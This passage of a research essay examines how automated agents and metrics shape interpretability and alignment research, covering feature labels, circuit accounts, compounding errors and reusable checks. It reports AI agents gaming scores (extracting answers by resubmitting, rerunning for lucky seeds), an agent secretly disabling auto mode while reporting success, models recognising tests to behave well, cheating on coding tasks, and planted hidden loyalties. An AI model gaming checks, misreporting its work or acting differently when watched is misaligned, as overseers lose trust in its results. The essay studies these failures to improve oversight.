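| Delphi | 83.8% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Agent | 81.6% | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Human experts | 67.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |

In their summary, Parkhamchuk and Payne compare the humans' detection score of 58 percent with the other methods' overall averages, which makes the overall gap look about ten points wider than it is. The humans still clearly scored lowest, even though they had written their labels to meet the five criteria.

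The main reason seems to be that the experts were careful. A feature's strongest activity usually looks tidy, but more than 98 percent of its activity is weaker and much messier. The experts also looked at the weaker activity and qualified their labels to cover it. The scoring model predicted a feature's activity less well from these qualified labels than from blunt ones. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5 percent on detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59 percent.

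Another feature predicts words related to applications. The human label explained this and scored 55 percent, while Delphi's label described patterns in the input and scored 85.5 percent. A label about the next word is little help to a scorer that has to decide whether a passage activates the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 percent of features are like this, and found that every automated method mislabelled them.

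Some of the human labels may also have been worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them better by criteria that the experts had been trying to meet, and they describe manual testing for only some of the features. The scorer was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might handle qualifications in the labels better. So the study doesn't prove that the experts' labels were more accurate overall, but it does show that a team can't pick out the safe labels by setting a minimum score, because a label can score 85.5 percent while describing the wrong side of the feature.

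High scores are also fairly easy to get without understanding a feature better. In one run, the agent tried 45 rewordings seeking a 2 percent improvement and ran no further experiments. A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several styles of label and keeping the highest-scoring one.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models that had learned nothing because their weights were random. In many settings, the labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features of trained models. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the labels describe anything a model has learned.

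### A circuit account that later work builds on

People usually study a circuit in order to use the result, so an error in a circuit account is more likely to spread. Automatic methods for finding circuits can make such errors. Conmy and colleagues tested three of these methods on tiny models built from known programs, so that they could compare each method's circuit with the correct one, and all three methods made errors.

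In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) traced the shortfall to the answer key. The key included every connection that mattered when a researcher set its activity to zero, whereas the methods swapped in activity from another input, as in activation patching. One disputed connection carried only the position of each character, which is the same for every input, so swapping its activity changed nothing and the methods left it out. When Miller and colleagues rebuilt the key by swapping activity too, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Neither key was false, but the mismatch between the first key and the methods' tests made three good methods look flawed and would have misled anyone who chose between them on those scores.

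The Mary-and-John circuit depends on similar choices. Its discoverers reported that it retained 87 percent of GPT-2's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues tried other defensible versions of the test, and one gave a typical score well above 100 percent, which would mean the circuit did the task better than the whole model. They think a different test might have led the discoverers to a different circuit.

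An error in a circuit account can do harm because the next experiment often won't expose it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed addition with remembering which object is in which box, two tasks that a model handles in different ways. The usual procedure returned a single circuit, which scored 0.92 out of 1 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, as good as or better than the circuits found for each task separately. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the model used one mechanism for both.

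The same thing can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for instance by adding a third person to the sentence about Mary and John. Each variant's circuit also explained the other variant in only 43 of the 136 pairs they compared. In another 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits explained both variants, which may just mean that it is more general. A circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that job but 0.27 on recalling the eighth. A follow-up experiment that used the original kind of prompt would not have revealed this drop.

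A standard test score doesn't reliably identify the better of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size that came from the same discovery method. In one set of comparisons, the worse circuit got the better score in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method.

Unchecked circuit accounts therefore become a serious problem for later work almost as soon as anyone uses them. This is also true of accounts that people wrote and published. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six of these. One describes a large group of attention heads as fetching the object from the right box, but the agent found several heads in the group that didn't consistently do this.

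### How errors multiply

Suppose a conclusion depends on five findings all being right. Three might be about what certain features respond to, the fourth about which head reads those features, and the fifth about what that head does to the output. If each finding has a 70 percent chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

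| Findings the conclusion needs | Each 70% likely to be right | Each 90% likely | Each 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 34% | 73% | 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 60% |

For a 70 percent chance that all five findings are right, each would need a 93 percent chance. Review gets close to that if it catches 80 percent of errors and never rejects a sound finding. A finding that passes is then 92 percent likely to be right, and five that pass have a 66 percent chance of all being right.

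The 17 percent is the chance that the whole argument is sound. Even if it isn't, the conclusion could still be true by luck or for a different reason. The figure is too low if the findings share a source of error. For example, suppose there is a 15 percent chance that a faulty autoencoder makes all five wrong, and other, independent errors lower each finding's overall chance of being right to 70 percent. The chance that all five hold is then about 32 percent. But the findings will tend to fail together, so their consistency with one another is weaker evidence that they are right.

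Sometimes a researcher needs only one of the five findings to be right. Someone looking for a feature related to Spanish, for example, might try five candidates and keep whichever works. If each candidate has an independent 30 percent chance of being wrong, as before, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 percent. Unchecked findings are therefore much more useful as alternative leads than as steps in an argument.

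*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research programme on how people can steer groups of agents, warns that in open-ended research one uncaught error can invalidate a whole branch of later work. The further down the branch a problem appears, the harder it is to trace to its cause. The programme's author gives an example from using Claude Code to study how an agent could subvert a setting called auto mode. The agent reported a success, and the author asked it to refine the attack. The author discovered only several exchanges later that the agent had switched auto mode off.

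An interpretability researcher who commented on the proposal had seen agents turn single findings into general rules, usually because of outdated expectations and sometimes because of a bug. The researcher wrote that a wrong rule "can silently poison all subsequent research or close off productive paths entirely". When an agent wrongly rules out an approach, the mistake is particularly hard to correct because nobody runs the experiment that would reveal it.

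Neither of them counted how often this happens. Another commenter thought the proposal focused too much on the failings of current models. Better agents would help, but they are also likely to work for longer before a person checks their work. If each step is 90 percent reliable, ten dependent steps will all be correct only about a third of the time.

### When unchecked use is defensible

It is reasonable to use an unchecked finding if an error in it would have minor consequences, as judged by the decision rule for reviews, and would surface quickly, ideally in the next experiment. These conditions limit the waste from each error.

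Two more conditions stop errors from spreading. Anyone who builds on the finding should mark the new result as dependent on something unchecked. The finding should also come with a record of its source, including which model or agent produced it, from what data and with what tests. A spot audit can then estimate the error rate for that source, and the team can find everything affected if the source turns out to be faulty.

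Knowing the source also lets a team replace labels when better ones appear. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared labels that different models had written for the same features. A language model wrote texts to fit each label, and the label's score measured how well those texts activated the feature. In one layer of Gemma-2, Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, scored 21 percent, and labels by GPT-5 scored 39 percent. One default label described a feature as responding to "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about web pages didn't activate the feature at all, but a text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

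*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* describes a project on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The researchers searched an automatically labelled list of features for Llama 3.3 70B and found one called "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". They wanted to know whether steering with features like this would recover a model's hidden abilities better than steering with random features.

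This use meets all four conditions. If the label is wrong, the feature will probably do no better than the random ones, and the researchers will have lost little more than the time spent on the test. If the feature does better, their result depends on the comparison, not the label. Other researchers can look up the feature in the same list and see where its label came from.

**Using many labels together.** *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses existing Neuronpedia labels to study how models process stories. The researchers sorted features into groups for agency, events and the world of the story. They name the source of the labels and acknowledge that automatic labels can be too broad or miss a feature's second meaning. They also tested the labels against the features' activity. A classifier given only a label's text identified the group indicated by the feature's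 activity more often than chance.

Here the check was part of the same study, and a few wrong labels matter little among the 2,529 features used for one model. Intervening on those features had an effect of about 9 percentage points on English story completion and less than 3 on question answering, so the labels seem to correspond to something real. But "better than chance" is a weak standard. Meeting it supports claims about the groups but gives very little evidence that any one label is right.

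**Looking for lies with a deception feature.** Suppose a researcher scans transcripts with a feature labelled "deception" and reads every passage where it fires. The label is separate from all the others, its source is known, and a false alarm takes a minute to dismiss. This search looks as safe as the one for a sandbagging feature.

But the researcher will notice only false alarms. If the feature stays inactive during a lie, it flags no passage to read, and the transcript looks exactly like an honest one. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Secret Agenda* with a game that a model could win by lying about its secret role. All 38 models they tried lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one of the expected features, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. In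 Llama 3.3 70B, they turned deception-related features up and down without stopping the lies, although the same technique could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call these results preliminary. They ran as few as two trials on some models, and they can't tell whether the labels were wrong or the autoencoders had no feature for this kind of lying. But they knew when a model was lying because they had designed the game. A researcher with ordinary transcripts would not know, and might report that 10,000 of them showed no sign of deception. The next team could reasonably take that as evidence that the model is honest. Unchecked features can help researchers decide where to look for deception, but a model may still be deceptive when those features don't activate.

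### How unchecked claims lose their warnings

The argument against using unchecked findings is that people don't keep to these conditions. A language model guesses at a feature's label, and everyone involved knows it is a guess. Then someone needs a large set of labelled features and uses the guesses because no other set is available.

This has already happened in the training of models that explain other models. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe features, using automatic labels from Neuronpedia as "ground-truth explanations". One test measured how closely a new description matched the "gold" label from the same collection, so a model that corrected a bad label would score lower. A second test measured how well a description predicted the feature's activity. On this test, their best model scored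 45.6 and the gold labels scored 43.3. The second test also depended partly on Neuronpedia labels, because it used a simulator that the researchers had trained on them.

He and colleagues also began by training on default Neuronpedia labels and calling them "ground-truth labels". In their comparison, texts written from such labels scored 16 to 38 percent at triggering the feature, depending on the model and layer. They then trained their explainer with feedback from the features' real activity, and the finished version scored 27 to 58 percent. Bad labels at the start therefore don't have to ruin later results if a later step measures the features directly. The danger is greater when every later step relies on the labels.

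Both groups were open about where their labels came from. But readers who see the term "ground truth" have to trace the labels back to Neuronpedia to learn that a language model wrote them, and few will do so.

Warnings can also disappear when a language model summarises a result. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Most of the ten models tested did this to some extent even when told to be accurate. Newer models may do it less, but agents often work from other agents' summaries, so the losses can add up. If each summary had a 26 percent chance of dropping the words "nobody has checked this", the warning would survive three successive summaries only about 41 percent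 of the time.

Attaching a record of checks to each finding is more reliable than describing them in a sentence in a report, because a program can copy the record along with the label and give each new result the status of the weakest finding it depends on. This no longer works once someone has trained a model on the labels. The model's descriptions don't show which training examples were wrong, so the team has to treat each description as a new unchecked finding.

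## Moving researchers from checking findings to designing checks

The argument from Amdahl's law assumes that people review findings one at a time. They could instead design a reusable check that a computer runs on every finding of the same kind. To check a feature label, for example, a program could run a test like InterpAgent's on passages that should activate the feature and passages that should not. MechEvalAgent's checklists are partly reusable, but an AI reviewer has to interpret them again for each project.

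### When a reusable check pays for itself

Suppose a check takes 80 hours to design and cuts human time per finding from 2.2 hours to 0.3, because a person only has to read the results and look into anything odd. Each finding then takes 1.9 fewer hours, so by the 43rd finding the check has saved more time than it took to design (80/1.9 ≈ 42.1). If the check is used on N findings, the human time per finding, including design, is 0.3 + 80/N hours.

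| Findings the check serves | Human hours per finding | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 43 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 72 |

Designing the check takes all of the researcher's 20 weekly review hours for four weeks. If agents deliver 50 findings a week, 200 pile up in that time. With the check in place, the researcher can handle about 66 a week and clears the backlog in about 12 weeks. Without the check, the backlog would keep growing.

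These figures assume that the check keeps working. An agent that can see its score may find a way to raise it without doing better research, and someone then has to repair the check. If this happens once every 100 findings and each repair takes 20 hours, repairs add 0.2 hours per finding. If a person also has to recheck the 100 findings that passed, at 0.3 hours each, the total is at least 0.8 hours per finding and the maximum speedup falls from about 74 to 28. If agents got around the check once every ten findings, repairs alone would take more time than the check saves.

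A reusable check also makes the same mistake every time. If it can't detect an error that occurs in 5 percent of findings, about 50 findings in a batch of 1,000 will pass with that error. A person reading the findings one by one might notice the pattern after seeing the error three times.

### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest trial of this division of labour. People at Anthropic designed the test, and agents researched how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, a small model judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Its judgements, many of them wrong, served as training labels for a model eight times its size.

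The problem is outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score success without judging how anyone achieved it. The score is the share of the gap between the weak teacher and a properly trained student that a method recovers:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a student trained on correct labels would reach 80 percent, a student that learns from the teacher and reaches 75 percent scores 0.75.

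Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing results and code, and reached 0.97. The agents used 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they could invent methods while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which made the test data more like practice data.

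The agents also used this freedom to game the score. On a set of maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. On a coding set, they either worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be correct, or wrote tests and ran the code. They also trained with many random seeds and kept whichever result happened to score best. Some extracted the correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction and resubmitting, since a higher score meant the new answer was right.

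None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found others. Capping submissions stopped the tricks only when the cap was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers eventually used the maths and coding sets only to test ideas that agents had developed on the chat data. The best idea worked on both sets, while another worked on maths but failed on coding.

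The researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on a production system, applying it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training infrastructure. They chose an idea that had scored 0.78, not the one that had scored 0.97. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels, and on production data those preferences were too weak to help. The researchers suspect that they had not found the right way to draw them out. Even so, a high score showed only that the idea worked for the models and data on which the agents had developed it.

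Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving "from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals" that agents can optimise without overfitting. Their own experience supports this, since they put a lot of effort into removing patterns that agents could exploit, though they don't report how many hours, and still missed several. People still had to understand the winning methods, but Wen and colleagues say this took far less time than devising them would have.

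### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

A follow-up in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used stricter rules. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model.

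The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, combined with a geometric mean. This mean multiplies the shares, so a method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero. The agents never saw the test questions. A monitor, also running on Claude, read each method's code before training began. A separate benchmark, hidden from the agents, provided a further test. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark too.

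For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it owes something to luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger than it is by comparing the agents' best methods, which closed 85 percent of the deception gap, with the human proposals' average of 20 percent. In the same summary, the agents' best method is only 20 percent ahead of the best human one.

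The precautions against gaming seem to have worked fairly well. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, 26 of them for rerunning the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was the method that Chen and colleagues reported for any failure. The true number of cheating methods may be higher, because the monitor ran on the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots.

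The human work went into the benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, the team inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses by hand. Each failure had four to six benchmarks, including the hidden one, so the team inspected roughly 2,000 to 3,000 items in total. Assuming two minutes per item, this would take 67 to 100 hours, or about three minutes for each of the 1,601 methods. Other researchers had already built most of the benchmarks, so the checks required much more human work than this estimate includes.

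One of Chen and colleagues' checks shows how a design flaw affects every result. They tested whether each method damaged a model's general abilities, using a few hundred questions, few enough to run in minutes. A model could lose up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failed methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed this check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it only rules out a collapse in general abilities.

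This time the agents also did better on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 found training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The agent had been optimising for that audit, so its score probably overstates its performance. The title of the paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), leaves out "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure.

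### Grading circuit accounts against published ones

Neither trial was interpretability research. Some of the agents' methods used a model's internal activity, but only to get a better score, and nobody had to decide whether an explanation of that activity was true.

A program can grade some interpretability claims in the same way. It can test whether a feature fires on Portuguese text and whether turning the feature up makes the model write Portuguese, although the scorer in the SPAR study penalised careful labels. Circuit accounts are harder to grade because a claim like "this head moves the right name to the end of the sentence" doesn't come with a numerical measure.

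The obvious solution is to compare an agent's explanation with that of human experts, as Haklay and colleagues did in March 2026. Their agent receives a task, 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components, so it has to explain the components but not find them. It studies one component at a time. In each round it reads the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses and chooses experiments, such as activation patching or checking which words a head attends to. After an average of 4.5 rounds it gives a final description, and Claude then groups the components that seem to do the same job.

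The six published analyses cover the Mary-and-John task in two models, acronyms, the colours of objects, objects in boxes, and sentences that must be completed with a later year than the one they mention. GPT-5 compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones and judged which matched. The agent did fairly well on most tasks but rarely matched the experts completely.

Haklay and colleagues found that this score was a poor measure of how good the agent's accounts were. Some of the published answers were disputable. For example, one head was labelled a "previous-token head" but mostly attends to other words, so an agent that described it accurately would lose marks.

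Memorisation was also hard to spot. Both Claude and GPT-5, the judge, had memorised the Mary-and-John circuit. But Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms and still made mistakes, so its reports looked like independent work. For the task about objects in boxes, it could guess something close to the published mechanism without running an experiment. Test cases that a model hasn't memorised are hard to find because researchers have analysed few circuits in this much detail.

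The score also didn't measure how the agent reached its answer. Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a simpler system that receives a fixed set of results and answers once. Only the agent tested its ideas on new sentences, for example by replacing the two people with a company and its client, but the two systems scored about the same. A team that relied on this score would have no reason to prefer the system that tests its hypotheses.

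### Checking whether components can be swapped

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, as an agent might report, swapping them should hardly change what the model does. Each head has one set of weights that determines which words it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them. The check swaps each set in turn between the two heads and measures how much the model's next-word predictions change over 40 examples. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes.

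The next step is to see whether the agent's groups fit these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the head fits its own group much better than any other, and a negative score means it would fit better in another group. The table gives the average over all heads. A person doesn't have to look at any of the 2,016 pairs of heads in the largest circuit.

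| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groupings scored higher than random ones on every task, which suggests that the check measures something real. On four of the five tasks, the systems' groupings also tended to score higher the more closely they matched the published ones, but on the fifth, Pythia-160M, there was almost no relation. The agent's best grouping scored higher than the published one on three tasks, though it was the best of 15 attempts.

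The check covers only attention heads and five of the six tasks, and Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It also tests only whether an agent has grouped the heads well. If the agent groups three heads correctly but describes their function wrongly, the score doesn't drop. An agent rewarded for this score could measure the distances itself and group the heads without explaining any of them.

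### Measuring a feature directly

A benchmark can also combine an expert's answer with direct measurements. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts among the 131,072 features in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2. The agents wrote test passages, saw which features fired, and submitted one feature per concept.

Each submission received three scores. Rank compares how prominently the feature fires with how prominently a feature chosen by experts does. Selectivity measures how well the feature separates passages that express the concept from similar ones that don't. Steering is an AI judge's rating of how much of the concept appears in the model's replies when the feature is turned up. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for the experts' features. Agents came close to the experts on selectivity,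 with a best score of 92.9 against 98.9, but their best steering score was 31.5 against 57.8.

The results for Portuguese show what the combined score rewards:

| Feature chosen by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 100 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 100 | 88.8 | 64.2 |
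| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1 | 41.7 | 0 | 13.9 |

Claude Opus 5 made a plain mistake that any reasonable check would catch. It had written matching passages in Portuguese and English, and its chosen feature fired more strongly on the English one. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature is harder to judge. It separated Portuguese from everything else perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature, but it lost more than 30 points overall because it fires weakly. Tan and colleagues treat the weak firing as a shortcoming, since a weak feature is unlikely to be the model's main representation of the language, but someone who wanted a feature for steering might reasonably prefer it.

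### Models with a known planted answer

Researchers can avoid disputes over the right answer by building it into a model themselves. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. Each case lists ten facts, such as colour and horsepower, and the rule depends on one to four of them. An AI system sees ten of a model's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then has to predict the other 90. Its accuracy shows how much the tool helped.

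Some of the models explained their decisions truthfully, some gave false explanations and some had learned to give none. Without this variation, a tool might get credit for revealing something that anyone could have learned by asking the model. When the models gave truthful explanations, reading them worked at least as well as using any tool. When they gave none, predictions were 75.0 percent accurate without a tool, 74.9 percent with sparse autoencoder features and 79.7 percent with the best method. That method traces how much each fact contributes to the decision.

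Zhong and colleagues then let Claude Code try to improve on this. It ran 78 experiments in 25.5 hours for about $600, and people did little beyond keeping it going. On the car models it practised on, accuracy rose from 80.7 percent with the best existing method to 82.7 percent. On other kinds of decision, it rose from 79.2 to 80.6 percent. Both gains are small enough to be mostly noise, but the researchers could see that from the accuracy figures without reviewing 78 reports.

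An agent made more progress on *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 planted features. *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* reports that Claude raised the F1 score of the best design from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher. One improvement came from a 2010 paper the researcher had never heard of. But Claude's work still brought no clear gain on real language models, where the benchmarks are noisy and testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000.

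Some mistakes in this project didn't show up in the scores. In one experiment, a bug meant that Claude's idea never ran, and Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. The researcher noticed and had Claude run the experiment again. A score can show that an apparent success isn't real, but a good idea that fails because of a bug gets the same low score as a bad idea.

Tests with planted answers don't show whether real networks resemble the planted ones. Zhong and colleagues' rules use facts that appear by name in the input, whereas a model's own concepts may be spread over many components and have no name. *SynthSAEBench* describes itself as a lower-bound test, because a design that fails when the features are exactly as theory assumes is unlikely to work on a real model, though a design that passes may still fail there.

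The way researchers plant an answer also affects how easy it is to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. Their investigating agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary conversation and in 58.0 percent with the best tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents about the behaviour. The tool helped much less on models trained on example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. Nobody knows which method produces models more like one that developed a hidden behaviour by accident.

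### Practical proxy tasks

Researchers can also test interpretability methods on practical problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team urges other researchers to choose a proxy task, an objective task where success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal.

Their main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's alignment tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to awareness of being tested and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The real goal is to know how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise a situation as a test, and the proxy task is to suppress its awareness of being tested. A team can compare methods on this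 task without agreeing on how any of them works. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, did no better than the simpler technique.

The DeepMind team learned the value of such tasks from its own work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activity. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say what that meant for understanding the network. The team learned more by testing a practical prediction, that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data. The prediction mostly turned out to be false, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

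Agents can work on proxy tasks too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to search for better probe designs. It closed about half the gap in test error between a standard probe and a perfect one. In a comment on the account of Claude's sparse autoencoder work, one of the researchers later pointed out that the large early gain came from "climbing randomness", meaning that the search had kept changes that scored well by chance.

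A proxy can also fail to measure the goal it stands for. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model admits in its reasoning that it is about to lie. It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every lie the model doesn't admit to. Sheshadri and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They developed their tools by checking whether the output contained clues to the hidden behaviour, because full trials with the agent were too expensive. Some tools did well on that test but didn't help the agent, which ignored the clues, failed to tell them from noise or drew the wrong conclusion.

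Success on a proxy task also doesn't show that an explanation is correct. Subtracting a direction may suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested even if the direction represents something broader, such as suspicion of the user. That may not matter to a team that only wants a more honest test result, but it could matter a great deal if the team plans to use the same direction to monitor a model.

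### Whether progress can be verified automatically

The optimistic view is that enough proxy tasks can replace human judgement about explanations. A good account of a network should make its behaviour easier to predict, so researchers can collect questions whose answers are hard to predict but easy to confirm, such as which example in a prompt helps a model most, or what score it could reach with the best possible prompt. One agent develops an interpretability method using some of these questions. Another agent applies the method to new questions, and the method's score is how much faster or more accurate that agent is with the method than without it.

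This would be hard to game by memorising published work, and tricks that suit only one question would help little. *Pando* already does much the same on a small scale by comparing predictions made with and without a tool. Its results suggest that the approach is feasible but that progress may be slow, at least with current methods.

High scores might also come from methods that nobody can understand. A program that predicts behaviour through thousands of unrelated shortcuts would score well without showing how the network works. Such a program may be enough to predict everyday behaviour. It is less reassuring for a goal that a model would pursue over months, because no easily answered question covers so long a period.

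In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue against relying on automatic checks. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding how much a set of experiments reveals about whether a future model is safe. Researchers can't measure that safety directly, so they have to measure something else and judge how relevant it is. They also have to combine many results that may share a hidden flaw.

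Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' errors on such tasks would be harder to catch than people's. Developers train agents on human approval, which removes only the errors that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model taking it.

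The argument is mostly theoretical. The paper cites figures for current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat in 45 percent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but people detected that cheating, and errors that nobody detects don't appear in such figures. Science has usually corrected such errors eventually, because later work built on them and failed. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but think a developer may release a dangerous model before the correction comes. Their worry therefore applies most to release decisions and much less to errors such as a wrong account of how a model completes acronyms.

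The two sides agree about tasks that a program can score. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason for choosing failures with public benchmarks, whose scores determine whether a method works. But people still had to decide that the benchmarks measured deception or sycophancy, and there is no benchmark for a failure too rare or too new for anyone to have studied.

### Whether designing checks becomes the next limit

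Reusable checks remove the limit on how many findings people can review, but only for findings that resemble each other. One check for feature labels can serve millions of them. Circuit accounts vary more, and a check that compares attention heads doesn't work on other components. If a new research question produces fewer than 43 findings that the same check can handle, reviewing them by hand takes less time than designing the check. The human time required then depends on how many new kinds of question a laboratory asks.

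Agents can also speed up the design. They can write the code, plant errors to see whether the check detects them, and try to get bad findings past it before anyone relies on it. A reader of the sparse autoencoder project suggested having a second Claude search for versions of the benchmark on which the new designs fail. A program can grade this work because the planted errors are known. If agents did 60 of the 80 hours of work, a check would save enough time to make up for the remaining 20 hours after 11 findings.

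People would spend the remaining 20 hours deciding what the check should measure and looking at examples of what passes. This work deserves more care than any single review, because a flawed check can repeat its error across many findings. If a check wrongly passes 5 percent of 1,000 findings and each error wastes 9 hours, 450 hours are lost. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design their own measures eventually, and warn that a flaw in one would spread to all the research that optimises for it.

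Some of this work would also take just as long with faster agents. The DeepMind team worked on rebuilding activity more accurately, and agents could probably have done that in a few weeks. But the team would still have had to realise that the accuracy of the rebuilt activity was the wrong thing to measure.
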